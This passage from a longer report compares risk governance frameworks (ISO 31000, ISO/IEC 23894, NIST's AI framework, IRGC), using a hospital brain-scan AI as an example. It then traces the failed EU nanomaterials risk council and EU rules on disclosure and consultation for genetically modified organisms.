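Treatment options include stopping the activity, removing the source of the risk, buying insurance and knowingly keeping the risk. Managers may also increase a risk to pursue an opportunity, which makes sense only if risk is defined to include good outcomes. If no treatment reduces a risk enough, ISO advises managers to record it and keep it under review. They can still stop the activity, but the standard has no direct counterpart to IRGC's verdict that a risk is intolerable.

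### One system, two sets of criteria

According to ISO, risk criteria should reflect "the organization's values, objectives and resources". Two organisations can therefore follow the standard properly and set different risk limits for the same system.

A hospital might use an AI system to flag probable bleeding on brain scans, so that a doctor looks at those scans first. If the system misses a bleed, the patient waits in the ordinary queue. In this example, the hospital scans 10,000 patients a year, of whom 200 have a bleed, and the system has two settings.

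| Setting | Share of bleeds missed | Patients missed per year | Share of healthy scans flagged | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5% | 10 | 10% | 980 |
| Sensitive | 2% | 4 | 20% | 1,960 |

The hospital's main objective is to treat urgent patients in time. After consulting its doctors, it sets a limit of five missed bleeds a year. The standard setting would exceed that limit, so the hospital wants the sensitive one and will pay for the extra reading hours.

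The developer wants to sell the system, keep its regulatory approval and avoid legal claims. It knows that customers cancel when false alarms overwhelm their staff. Its criteria are that the system finds at least 94 per cent of bleeds and flags no more than 15 per cent of healthy scans. The standard setting meets both, but the hospital's preferred setting fails the second.

Neither organisation has misapplied ISO 31000. But if 200 similar hospitals use the system, it misses 2,000 patients a year at the standard setting and 800 at the sensitive one, while each hospital sees a difference of only six. The developer could calculate these totals, but its criteria are percentages and don't require it to. ISO's advice to consider consequences for outsiders gives a conscientious developer a reason to do so, but doesn't specify what total would be too high. Patients bear the consequences of both organisations'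 decisions, and neither organisation needs their agreement.

### Risk as harm in Guide 51

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical standards, define risk differently in ISO/IEC Guide 51, their guide for committees that draft safety standards. The 2014 edition defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values.

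For the brain scanner, the hospital and the developer would both have to start with the harm to a patient who waits too long. Lost sales would no longer count as a risk, but false alarms still would if they delayed other patients' care. Both organisations would be considering the same harm, though they might still set different limits because Guide 51 does not tell them how to find out what society's values are.

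An organisation that looked only for harm in Guide 51's sense could overlook discrimination or a loss of privacy, since these may injure nobody physically. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 23894, keeps the definition of risk based on objectives. Its European edition, ISO's *Information technology* (2024), has the same text, including a warning that the two meanings of "risk" often confuse people who try to apply the standards.

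### Basabe's comparison

In 2016 Pedro Basabe, of the Swiss technical university EPFL, compared IRGC's framework with six other texts. Basabe, in *Comparing and Contrasting Approaches to Risk Governance*, wrote the study for IRGC and covered:

- ISO 31000, in a draft of April 2016;
- the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which UN member states adopted in 2015;
- guidance on risk in regulation from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (2012);
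- the OECD's recommendation on critical risks (2014), addressed to central governments;
- the national risk assessments of the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

Basabe found that the texts mostly agree. They all deal with many hazards together, link risk to wider decisions about government or management, and put assessment before action. He attributed the differences mainly to who wrote each text, for whom, and in what vocabulary. He also noted that academics know IRGC's framework better than governments do. Governments may take inspiration from it, but in his view they need to develop their own version before officials will feel responsible for implementing it.

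The frameworks converge at the level of a flow chart, but the convergence is less convincing when one compares their definitions. Basabe sets several of these definitions side by side in an appendix.

| Term | IRGC | ISO 31000 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | An uncertain consequence for something humans value | The effect of uncertainty on objectives |
| Risk assessment | Identifying and estimating the possible consequences | Identification, analysis and evaluation |
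| Risk evaluation | A judgement that brings in wider social values | A comparison of the analysis with the risk criteria |
| Risk management | Choosing and carrying out measures that benefit society and prevent harm | All coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk |

The most important difference between IRGC and ISO 31000 is when evaluation happens. IRGC makes the value judgement a separate step, after experts have gathered the evidence. Under ISO 31000, much of that judgement happens at the start, when the organisation sets its criteria, and evaluation is then largely a matter of comparing results with those criteria. A reader used to IRGC's terms might mistake an ISO "risk assessment" for a statement of facts, when it also includes a value judgement about the risk.

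Basabe compared texts to find common ground that could support further collaboration, and did not examine the decisions people made with them. Even the texts differ on who decides and what the public learns. The UK government, for example, prepares a classified assessment every two years and publishes an unclassified register of the same risks. The Dutch Council of Ministers decides whether to strengthen the country's defences against the risks its analysts have ranked. ISO 31000 leaves both matters to each organisation.

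### Consultation is not concern assessment

Both ISO and IRGC want organisations to listen to outsiders, but in different ways. For ISO, consultation means obtaining feedback and information to support a decision, and participants can expect their feedback to help shape it. The organisation chooses whom to ask and how. IRGC's concern assessment is a study that produces its own findings.

A hospital that invites ten patients to discuss the brain scanner has consulted them in ISO's sense. It still does not know how common their worries are, or whether some groups distrust automated decisions so much that they avoid the hospital. It could find out with a survey, but a survey alone would not give patients any influence over the decision.

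The texts also treat perceptions differently. ISO lists perceptions of risk, along with biases and differences of opinion, among the influences on the analysis that managers should document. It also recommends that decision-makers take account of perceived consequences. IRGC's model makes perceptions a subject of study. Basabe counted this among the model's innovations and wrote that concern assessment matters as much as factual assessment, which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that the two frameworks differ more in terminology than in concepts.

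ISO's risk management committee now has a working group on societal risk management, which ISO lists separately from the group revising ISO 31000.

### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 23894 follows the clauses of ISO 31000 one by one and adds advice for organisations that develop, supply or use AI. Often it adds nothing. For three of the eight general principles, ISO offers no guidance beyond the parent standard. Elsewhere the additions are more substantial:

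- People affected: an AI system may affect more people than its makers foresaw, including other parts of society. ISO recommends dialogue with diverse groups, who can help to define fairness, identify bias and say where a human should supervise the system.
- Missing history: past data on AI may be scarce, so developers should track new uses of their systems, and users can keep records for the system's whole lifetime. Contracts and intellectual property may limit this tracking.
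- Change: some systems continue to learn after release, which can affect an organisation's ability to keep its contractual guarantees.
- Skills: staff may lose expertise as they rely on AI for decisions, and ready-made tools allow people to build systems they do not fully understand.
- Inventory: an organisation should document where it develops or uses AI.

ISO also suggests comparing an AI system with whatever it replaces. For the brain scanner, a hospital would ask how many bleeds doctors missed before they had the system, and whether they will still spot a bleed it doesn't flag after years of relying on it. The developer would want to know if a hospital had started using it on children. These are good questions that ISO 31000 alone might not prompt.

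ISO expects the organisation's governing body to define its overall appetite for risk and delegate the rest to management, so the authority to set limits stays within the organisation. It also advises top management to consider issuing statements about its commitment to managing AI risk, to increase stakeholders' confidence, but a developer could publish such a statement without revealing how many bleeds its system misses.

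A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation handles its AI. Outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets these requirements, which include assessing a system's potential consequences for individuals, groups and societies. This gives outsiders' interests a firmer place than they have in ISO 31000. ISO presents ISO/IEC 23894 as a source of methods for this work. A certificate shows that an organisation has a working management system, but not that the certifier or anyone else agreed with its risk limits.

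### The NIST AI framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework borrows from ISO's definition of risk and accepts that effects can be positive. But it also lists possible harms to people (individuals, communities and society at large), organisations and ecosystems, so it covers the patient with the missed bleed whatever the developer's objectives are.

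NIST divides the work into four functions and breaks these down into 72 subcategories, each describing a result that an organisation should achieve.

| Function | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and builds habits that support the other three functions |
| Map | Establishes what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it may affect |
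| Measure | Tests and tracks the system, for instance for accuracy, safety, security, privacy and bias |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, decides whether to proceed, treats the risks and responds to incidents |

Several subcategories of the NIST framework concern people outside the development team. Under Govern 5.1, an organisation has policies for collecting and using feedback from those "external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system". Under Measure 3.3, users and affected communities can report problems and appeal against the system's results. Under Manage 4.3, the organisation reports incidents and errors to "relevant AI actors, including affected communities".

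Measure 1.3 gives organisations considerable discretion over who assesses their systems and how much they consult affected communities. Regular assessments should involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers" and/or independent assessors, so a company can rely on its own staff. It should also consult affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates a lot of risk can conclude that it needs to consult few people. In IRGC's model, by contrast, stakeholders help to judge how much risk is tolerable.

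Under Govern 4.2, teams "document the risks and potential impacts" of their AI technology and communicate more widely about the impacts. The organisation should also determine and document its risk tolerance (Map 1.5) and document the risks that remain for buyers and users (Manage 1.4). The developer of the brain scanner would thus have a record of the patients its standard setting misses, but NIST does not require it to publish the record or send it to a regulator.

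NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", but it goes further than ISO 31000 in one respect. Where risks are unacceptable, for example because severe harm is occurring or a catastrophe is possible, NIST advises organisations to safely stop development and deployment until they can manage the risks. This is close to judging the risks intolerable, although each organisation decides for itself when risks are unacceptable.

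Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, examined 16 AI risk assessment frameworks they had found in November 2022, including a draft of NIST's. They classified 13 as procedural and three, including NIST's, as descriptive. NIST's draft was one of only five that explicitly covered people's ability to challenge an AI system's decisions. Xia and colleagues considered it unclear how well such frameworks assessed and reduced risks.

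In July 2024 NIST added a profile that adapts the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The profile describes 12 risks, including confidently stated falsehoods, harmful bias and easier access to information about chemical or biological weapons. It suggests more than 200 actions and links them to the framework's subcategories. A developer can use it as a checklist, but still has to decide how much of each risk to accept.

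### Editions and revisions

ISO reviewed and confirmed the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 in 2023, and has since marked it for revision. Consultation on a committee draft of the third edition ran from 7 January to 1 March 2026. The new edition will replace the 2018 text, and ISO has summarised both editions in the same words.

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 23894 is still current. European standards organisations approved it without changes in February 2024, which obliged their members in 34 countries to adopt it as a national standard, though not as law. ISO/IEC 23894 cites the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 by date, so a third edition of ISO 31000 will not automatically change the AI guidance.

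NIST published its framework in 2023 and planned a formal review by 2028, but in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing a subject from a voluntary framework does not stop companies from assessing it, but those that use the framework as a checklist may overlook it.

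## Nanomaterials: an attempt to build a risk governance council

Nanomaterials are materials on a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres, while a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick. Companies use them in catalysts, electronics, medicines and many consumer goods. Between 2019 and 2023, three EU-funded research projects tried to set up a permanent European council to help govern the risks of nanomaterials, and adapted IRGC's framework for the council to use.

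### Why existing rules fitted badly

Regulators traditionally identify a chemical by its composition, but the size and shape of its particles matter too. A gram of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, has a total surface area of about half a sheet of A4 paper if its particles are spheres 50 micrometres across. If the spheres are 50 nanometres across, the surface area is nearly 30 square metres, and there are a billion times as many particles. Gov4Nano's *How can risk governance keep pace* (2022), a memorandum from the three projects, explains that physical characteristics such as size and shape drive how nanomaterials behave in tests, whereas the behaviour of ordinary chemicals depends mainly on their chemistry.

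The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) introduced the term "nanoform" for a particular variant of a substance, and wanted to group variants similar enough to have the same toxicity. Isigonis, Afantitis and colleagues (2020), in *Risk governance of emerging technologies*, pointed out that nobody had established where one group ends and the next begins. For example, scientists did not know whether 50-nanometre titanium dioxide particles with an 80:20 mix of two crystal forms had the same biological effects as particles with a 75:25 mix. Testing every variant separately would be very expensive, but an overly broad group could hide a harmful variant.

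Some toxicologists think the novelty was exaggerated. *Particle toxicology and health* says there was "much less new" in the field than researchers first thought, because properties they already knew from larger particles and fibres could also explain the toxicity of nanoparticles. But it also says that nanoparticles have different health effects from the chemicals they consist of, and that assessors should consider how long the particles last in the body.

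Assessors also lacked data on exposure. Manufacturers use silver nanomaterials in inkjet printing and in wound dressings, and a patient with silver on an open wound is exposed very differently from someone handling a printed page. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires a company to consider all possible uses of a nanomaterial when registering it, while US chemicals law allows registration for a specific use. Isigonis and colleagues noted that the EU approach places a heavy burden on small firms and will still miss some uses. They suggested that regulators could group nanomaterials by use, as the United States does to a limited extent by regulating nanosilver under its pesticide rules.

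From 2020, amendments to REACH required companies to provide information specifically about nanomaterials. Some existing test methods did not work for nanomaterials, and for some effects no method existed, although products were already on the market. Germany had asked the European Commission in 2017 for money and political support to fill these gaps. The request led to the Malta Initiative, in which member states, the Commission, ECHA and industry work on adapting the OECD's test guidelines.

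### Voluntary and compulsory reporting

To estimate exposure, an authority needs to know who makes a nanomaterial, how much they make and what it is used for. Governments first asked companies to volunteer this information. The United Kingdom ran a reporting scheme from 2006 to 2008, and the US Environmental Protection Agency started one in 2008, but few companies took part in either. Reporting meant disclosing commercial information and risking awkward questions, which competitors could avoid by not taking part.

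Since 2013, France has required anyone who produces, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a substance in nanoparticle form in a year to declare the quantity and uses. The authorities receive the individual declarations, while the public gets only summaries. The declarations help officials work out where exposure may occur, but they do not replace toxicity tests, and a shopper cannot use the summaries to find out what is in a particular brand of paint.

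### From IRGC's white paper to a joint framework

IRGC turned to nanotechnology soon after publishing its general framework. In a 2006 white paper, Renn and Mihail Roco, a nanotechnology adviser at the US National Science Foundation, distinguished between passive and active nanostructures. Passive ones, such as particles in a coating, keep the same properties during use and mainly raise questions about toxicity and exposure. Active ones, such as a drug carrier that responds to its surroundings in the body, change as they work and can also raise ethical and social questions, for instance about altering human abilities. In IRGC's terms, active nanostructures add ambiguity to uncertainty, which calls for a wider range of participants.

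Isigonis and colleagues started from IRGC's steps and set out the theory for a framework specific to nanomaterials. The framework would include a toolkit for independent assessments, take account of stakeholders' needs and views, and continuously incorporate new science. A council would implement it.

RiskGONE's *Risk Governance Council*, a web page from one of the three projects, lists the planned parts of a tool to support decisions:

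- physical and chemical characterisation of the material, what happens to it in the environment, and dose;
- hazards to people and to the environment;
- environmental, social and economic impacts;
- ways to reduce, transfer and communicate the risk.

The list covers more than toxicology but has no concern assessment, though the part on social impacts might overlap with one. RiskGONE also tested guidelines for assessing ethical impacts and collected stakeholders' feedback on them, as Malsch, Isigonis and colleagues (2023) report in *Testing ethical impact assessment for nano risk governance*.

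Stakeholders also helped write the framework. The 2020 article's 45 authors included employees of Procter & Gamble, a plastics industry association and an environmental organisation that works on technical standards. They wanted a broad set of civil society interests to guide decisions about nanomaterials. Yet they define risk communication more narrowly than IRGC does, as explaining safe use, responding to concerns that testing may have missed, and telling the public when rigorous tests have found no risk. By that stage a product already exists, so it is late for people to influence which questions scientists study.

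The hope was to extend the framework to other advanced materials and emerging technologies. The sequence of steps could transfer fairly easily, since it came from a general model. The tools would be harder to transfer, because a model of how nanoparticles spread through a lake doesn't help assess a technology that harms people in some other way.

The three projects later developed a joint framework, which Säämänen, Florin and Huertas (2021) called an "adaptation of the IRGC approach" in *Nanotechnology Risk Governance Framework (NRGF)*.

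### Four designs for a council

The three projects, RiskGONE, Gov4Nano and NANORIGO, began in January 2019 with money from Horizon 2020, then the EU's research programme. According to DECHEMA's *Whitepaper Evaluates Opportunities and Risks of Nanomaterials* (2020), they had 82 partners and a combined budget of €18.3 million.

RiskGONE originally planned a permanent European Risk Governance Council that would pay for itself and outlast the project. Its members would come from EU member states, public authorities, science, civil society and industry. They would review the evidence and give opinions on the safety of nanomaterials in particular products. Elsewhere, RiskGONE described the council's task as providing "governance decisions", which suggests more authority than giving opinions does.

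The projects soon agreed to design a single council together and appointed a task force with three people from each project. *Initial NRGC operational plan* (Aitken, Christopher and colleagues, 2021) describes the four options the task force considered. Two were intergovernmental and two non-governmental, and in each pair one body would only inform people while the other would also give advice.

| Option | Status | Role | Main audience | Funding |
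|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Intergovernmental | Inform | Policymakers and regulators | European Commission and member states |
| Advisory Committee | Intergovernmental | Inform and advise | Policymakers and regulators | European Commission and member states |
| Center | Non-governmental | Inform | All EU stakeholders | European Commission, member states, research programmes and commissioned research |
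| Roundtable | Non-governmental | Inform and advise | All European stakeholders | Member organisations, plus public and private funds |

In December 2020 the task force presented these options to about 31 outside stakeholders at an online meeting. Ten came from industry, nine from universities, eight from government and four from civil society. Aitken and colleagues acknowledged that the small number of civil society participants made that group's scores less representative. The task force then combined features of all four options in a blueprint, which it completed in 2021.

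Under the blueprint, the council would:

- maintain the risk governance framework, which organisations could choose to use;
- advise stakeholders, including regulators, on request or on its own initiative;
- look for emerging risks;
- hold roundtable meetings, where stakeholders could agree on joint positions;
- run an online portal with data, tools and guidance.

The council could not approve, restrict or ban a material. The task force also required it not to duplicate or interfere with the work of existing organisations. It could help others with the appraisal and evaluation steps of IRGC's framework, but regulators would still decide whether a risk was tolerable.

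### Money and independence

The blueprint describes the council as independent. Members would support it with money or in kind, and a board of funding members would set its annual agenda. A small executive staff and people on loan from member organisations would run it. Funding options were still "under discussion", but the task force hoped for core funding from the EU, member states and other stakeholders, with extra income from commissioned projects.

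This arrangement would have put the council's independence at risk. A board of funders would have chosen which risks to examine, and a chemical company could afford a place on it more easily than a small environmental group. Staff on loan from a manufacturer might also have had to work on that manufacturer's products. Public core funding would have reduced both problems, but nobody had promised any.

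At meetings in April 2021, 54 of 59 participants said that the proposed council would add value, and all 42 who answered a later question wanted to go ahead with it. Most of them worked on projects set up to create a council, so their support is weak evidence of demand elsewhere. Participants also worried about clashes with regulators, and asked why regulators did not support the council and whether anyone had rigorously checked which gaps it would fill. Some wanted endorsement from governments and other influential organisations, but according to the evaluation of their answers, this could have made the council look less neutral.

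### What happened to the council

The blueprint mentioned a possible launch in 2022. In May of that year, Gov4Nano (2022) instead presented "a new concept", an EU Nano Risk Governance House. By January 2023 there were two options, and Gov4Nano (2023) was asking outside organisations to back one of them. The first, a Roundtable, would meet to work on particular problems when the European Commission asked it to or its own board decided to. It would need little or no budget, but nobody would maintain the data and tools that the projects had produced. The second, a House, would do the same work and also maintain the data and tools, which would require substantial investment and regular funding.

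The projects held their final conference in Paris that month. Gov4Nano's *Future-proof Approaches for Risk Governance* (2023), a summary of the discussions, still lists choosing an organisational form as a task to be done. Project funding was about to run out, and the EU's next research programme did not continue the part that had paid for this work.

The council still did not exist in June 2025, when *A Nano Risk Governance Portal supporting risk governance of nanomaterials* (Isigonis, Bouman and colleagues, 2025) described the online portal that remained. It is run by an international steering committee of representatives from the organisations that built it. The committee updates the content, decides what to add, and may transfer the portal to a legal entity if a more formal organisation is ever founded.

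The portal is a free catalogue of regulations, guidance, databases and assessment tools. For example, a small manufacturer worried about workers who handle a nanopowder can filter the list for tools on workplace exposure and find NanoSafer, which uses details of the material and the workplace to help users choose protective measures. The developers considered an integrated system in which users could run all the tools and pass results between them, but decided against it because the software was incompatible, some licences forbade it, and short-lived research projects could not employ staff to maintain it.

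The portal took over one of the council's five planned activities. Its committee does not issue opinions on the safety of materials or serve as a forum where industry and environmental groups agree on joint positions. The wider campaign has shifted to advanced materials in general. RIVM (2024), the Dutch public health institute that coordinated Gov4Nano, reported that the three projects were calling for a European approach to governing those materials as soon as possible.

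### Why the framework was easier to adopt than the council

Anyone can use IRGC's steps without permission, but a council needs a continuing budget and a role that other institutions accept. In the EU, ECHA, the European Food Safety Authority and the European Medicines Agency already dealt with nanomaterials in their own fields. The task force tried to avoid conflict by giving the council only supporting tasks, but this may also have left governments with little reason to pay for it. Early in the design work, participants had listed the Commission's doubts about the council's value as a factor to consider, and had noted that the agencies' own budgets were shrinking.

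Lack of urgency is another plausible explanation. The task force wrote that no major incidents with nanomaterials had been recorded in recent years, although a decade of research had not produced a clear consensus on the risks. Governments rarely create an institution to manage a danger before it has hurt anyone, which is another instance of Collingridge's dilemma. Most of the evidence about the council comes from the people who wanted it. They recorded the obstacles they met, but their documents can't establish whether Europe needed the council or whether the existing agencies were right to think they could manage without it.

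The Malta Initiative had a much narrower aim. Under REACH, companies had to supply test results and regulators had to judge them, so both needed test methods that worked. Gov4Nano credits the initiative with faster progress on test guidelines, which suggests cooperation is easier to organise around a specific legal requirement than around risk governance as a whole. But by late 2022 the initiative had no secure funding under the new research programme.

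## Genetically modified organisms in the EU: disclosure and consultation required by law

The EU can approve or ban genetically modified organisms (GMOs), a power the proposed nanomaterials council would not have had over products. Its laws specify what companies must disclose and when the public may comment. A GMO is an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. With a few exceptions for older techniques, nobody may release a GMO into the environment or sell it in the EU without written consent.

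Two main laws govern genetically modified organisms in the EU. *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) covers field trials and non-food products such as cut flowers. *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) covers food and animal feed, and assigns the scientific assessment to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). For a crop that farmers will grow and people will eat, a company can submit a single application under the regulation, with an environmental assessment that meets the directive's standards.

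Companies have to introduce GMOs step by step, reducing containment and enlarging the release only if the results so far suggest that this is safe. Renn recommends this kind of measure for uncertain risks. The step-by-step approach is less reassuring if an early release does lasting damage, and the directive's preamble acknowledges that effects on the environment may be irreversible.

### From field trial to authorisation

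Suppose a company has developed an insect-resistant maize and wants European farmers to grow it.

1. Field trial: the company sends the national authority a technical dossier, an environmental risk assessment and a monitoring plan. The authority has 90 days to decide, plus up to 30 more if it consults the public. The European Commission listed compulsory consultation on trials among the directive's key requirements in 2007, but each country chooses how to consult.
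2. Study notification: since 2021, the company has also had to tell EFSA about each safety study that it commissions for a future application.
3. Application: the company submits its studies, risk assessment, a method for detecting the maize in food, and proposals for labelling and monitoring. EFSA publishes the file without the confidential parts and asks whether anyone has other relevant data.
4. Scientific opinion: EFSA aims to finish within six months, but the clock stops while it waits for more information. If farmers will grow the crop, a national authority carries out the environmental assessment for EFSA.
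5. Public comment: under *Genetically Modified Food* (2007), the regulation's chapter on food, EFSA publishes its opinion and people have 30 days to send comments to the Commission.
6. Decision: the Commission drafts a decision and the member states vote on it.
7. After approval: the authorisation lasts ten years and is renewable. The company monitors the crop and reports the results.

A product that is not food goes through a national authority, which has 90 days to report. If the authority is in favour, other countries and the Commission have 60 days to object. If they object, the decision moves to EU level unless they withdraw their objections. If the first authority is against the product, it rejects the application, but the company may apply again in another country.

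At step 5, people comment on a finished scientific opinion. They can still influence the Commission's decision, but it is late to suggest that the assessors should have studied something else.

### What a company may keep secret

A company can ask the authority to keep information confidential, and must give reasons that the authority can verify. The authority makes the decision. But the European Union's directive lists information that can never be secret:

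- a general description of the GMO, the company's name and address, and the purpose, location and intended uses of the release;
- the plans for monitoring and for emergencies;
- the environmental risk assessment.

In 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled that a government could not withhold the location of GM crop trials on grounds of public order. The case began when Pierre Azelvandre, who lived in Alsace, France, asked the local authorities where companies were testing GM crops. Officials were reluctant to tell him because protesters had been destroying trial crops. According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, the court reasoned that the directive gives the public a right to this information as well as a right to be consulted, and that public registers must include the location of every release.

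The EU requires more disclosure than international law does. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty adopted in 2000, governs the movement of living modified organisms between countries. Under its Article 21, a summary of the risk assessment cannot be confidential, whereas under the EU directive the assessment itself cannot be. Article 23 requires governments to consult the public about decisions and publish the results, but "in accordance with their respective laws", so a country with weak consultation laws can comply without changing them. Under Article 20, governments share their laws and decisions through the online Biosafety Clearing-House, where the entry *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records the EU's new law on plant breeding.

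### The transparency rules of 2019

The public could read a company's risk assessment, but often not the full studies behind it. This led to a major dispute over glyphosate, a weedkiller that farmers use on many GM crops. EFSA concluded in 2015 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, relying partly on unpublished industry studies. More than a million people signed a European Citizens' Initiative calling for a ban on glyphosate and for public authorities, rather than manufacturers, to commission the studies used to approve pesticides. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled EFSA's refusals to release parts of the glyphosate studies.

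Three months later the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which covers GMOs as well as pesticides and other products in the food chain. It has applied since 27 March 2021. The regulation aims for greater transparency and more reliable, objective and independent studies, according to *The European Transparency Regulation*, an overview by the French food safety agency ANSES.

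Advance notification makes it harder to hide unfavourable results. If a company commissions three feeding studies and submits only the two that found no harm, EFSA can see from the notifications that one is missing. Laboratories in the EU have to notify studies too. An application that relies on a study nobody notified is invalid unless the company has a good reason for the omission. Without a good reason, the company must notify the study and then wait six months before EFSA considers the application again.

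EFSA publishes the submitted studies early in its assessment, so outside scientists can examine the data before EFSA reaches a conclusion. It also asks people whether other relevant data exist. When a company plans new studies to renew an existing authorisation, EFSA consults on their design before the studies start. This improves on the 30-day comment period because outsiders can influence the evidence while EFSA is still gathering or examining it.

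The regulation also replaced a broad right to claim secrecy with a short list of information that companies can ask to keep confidential. The list includes manufacturing processes, commercial links, and business information such as market shares. For GMOs, it also includes breeding strategies and DNA sequences, except the sequences that laboratories need to detect the GMO. The company must show that disclosure could harm it significantly.

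The EU rejected the campaigners' larger demand, so companies still commission and pay for most of the studies. The Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own in exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results. The regulation gave the Commission until March 2026 to evaluate EFSA's performance. Cases in which EFSA changed its opinion because an outsider found an error or supplied a missing study would be better evidence of success than the number of studies on EFSA's website.

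### The vote and the national opt-outs

EFSA advises on safety but does not decide whether the EU should accept a crop. The Commission may also consider "other legitimate factors", and it must explain any departure from EFSA's opinion.

Representatives of the member states then vote. A qualified majority requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Suppose 14 governments representing 60 per cent of the population support the maize, eight oppose it and five abstain. Neither side has a qualified majority, which is required for rejection as well as approval. The governments vote again in an appeal committee, and if the result is the same, the Commission may authorise the maize.

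Authorising GM food and feed without the support of the member states' committee was meant to be exceptional but became routine, as the Commission acknowledged in 2015. Governments could oppose a crop or abstain, knowing that the Commission would probably approve it and take the blame. In IRGC's terms, unelected officials were deciding which risks were tolerable because elected governments had not agreed.

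National governments also had little freedom to ban an approved crop. Under the safeguard clause in the European Union's directive, a government could do so only if new information, or a new scientific reading of existing information, gave it detailed grounds to consider the crop a risk to health or the environment. A government that simply did not want GM farming therefore had a reason to present its objection as scientific.

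Since a 2015 amendment, governments have been able to refuse cultivation of a GM crop without claiming that it is unsafe. While an application is pending, a government can ask the company to exclude its territory from cultivation. If the company refuses, the government can impose a ban on grounds such as land use, agricultural policy or social and economic effects, as long as its reasons do not conflict with the environmental risk assessment. By October 2015, 17 countries and four regions (Wallonia, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland) had used a transitional version of the procedure. The opt-out applies only to cultivation, so a country that bans farmers from growing a GM maize still has to allow its import and sale.

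### "GM Nation?"

The United Kingdom, then an EU member, tried to find out what the public thought before deciding whether to allow commercial GM crops. An independent steering board ran "GM Nation?", a national debate in the summer of 2003, with about £500,000 from the government. It began with nine workshops where members of the public raised the issues they cared about. Over six weeks, people attended roughly 675 meetings around the country and returned almost 37,000 feedback forms.

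Anyone could go to a meeting or fill in a form, so the board also recruited 77 people who had not been active in the controversy. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks finding out about GM crops, and then met again.

Respondents who filled in feedback forms were overwhelmingly hostile to GM crops, and 54 per cent never wanted them grown in the United Kingdom. The small groups were less hostile at first. As they learned more, they became more willing to accept some benefits, such as medical uses, but also more worried about the risks.

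Critics objected that the participants had selected themselves. People with strong views are more likely to attend a meeting about GM crops, and most of those who came were already opponents. The sociologist Tom Horlick-Jones led an independent evaluation of the debate, with a team that included Gene Rowe, co-author of the typology of public engagement. In the team's survey of 1,363 people, about 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. Outright rejection was therefore much less common than the forms suggested. The debate had also closed before the government published its review of the science, so participants could not discuss it.

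In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban in favour of deciding case by case. It approved one herbicide-tolerant maize in principle and opposed the beet and oilseed rape it had tested. These decisions reflected the results of large field trials of the crops' effects on farmland wildlife more than they reflected the debate. Bayer, the company behind the maize, withdrew it within weeks because of the conditions attached to its approval, so British farmers never grew it commercially.

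"GM Nation?" helped identify which issues people cared about, but its forms were a poor measure of how many people held each view. IRGC's concern assessment would need both kinds of information. The debate gave the public a chance to shape the questions early, but nobody had settled beforehand how the answers would affect the decision.

### Strong disclosure, little study of concerns

EU law gives outsiders far more information about GMOs than IRGC's voluntary framework does. A campaigner can demand to know where a trial is taking place or download the studies behind an application, and a company that refuses to cooperate cannot sell its product.

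The appraisal is narrower than IRGC recommends. Assessors examine direct, indirect, immediate and delayed effects on health and the environment, but nobody has to study what people value or fear about a particular crop. In its consultations, EFSA asks for scientific data. A farmer who fears dependence on one seed company can write to EFSA, but that fear would not help it decide whether the crop is toxic. The EU directive provides for advice from ethics committees, but on ethical issues "of a general nature", and that advice does not affect the authorisation procedure.

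GM crops are IRGC's example of an ambiguous risk, for which it wants civil society to join the discussion. In the EU, values enter the process mainly when governments vote on a crop and, since 2015, when they opt out of growing it. A good argument for this arrangement is that elected governments have a better claim to make value judgements than toxicologists do. But governments can vote without finding out what their citizens think or looking for common ground with other countries.

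### Plants from new genomic techniques

Scientists have developed more precise ways of changing plants since the EU wrote its directive. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at a chosen place in the plant's genome. Cisgenesis inserts genetic material from a plant that breeders could cross with the crop. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the directive covered organisms made with the new mutagenesis techniques, even where the change could have occurred naturally.

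The European Commission concluded in 2021 that the GMO rules were unsuitable for some plants obtained by new genomic techniques. In certain cases, no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one. The *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) therefore divides these plants into two categories. According to the Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the existing GMO rules still cover these plants.

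Category 1 is for plants that the EU considers equivalent to conventional ones. A plant made by targeted mutagenesis may contain insertions or substitutions of up to 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) each, and deletions of any length, with no more than three changes in any sequence that codes for a protein. The total limit is 20 changes per copy of the basic genome, so a tomato with two copies could have 40 changes, and bread wheat, which has six, could have 120. Different conditions apply to cisgenesis. Plants designed to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot qualify. Parliament requested this exclusion, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. Those plants, and any others that fail the criteria, belong to category 2.

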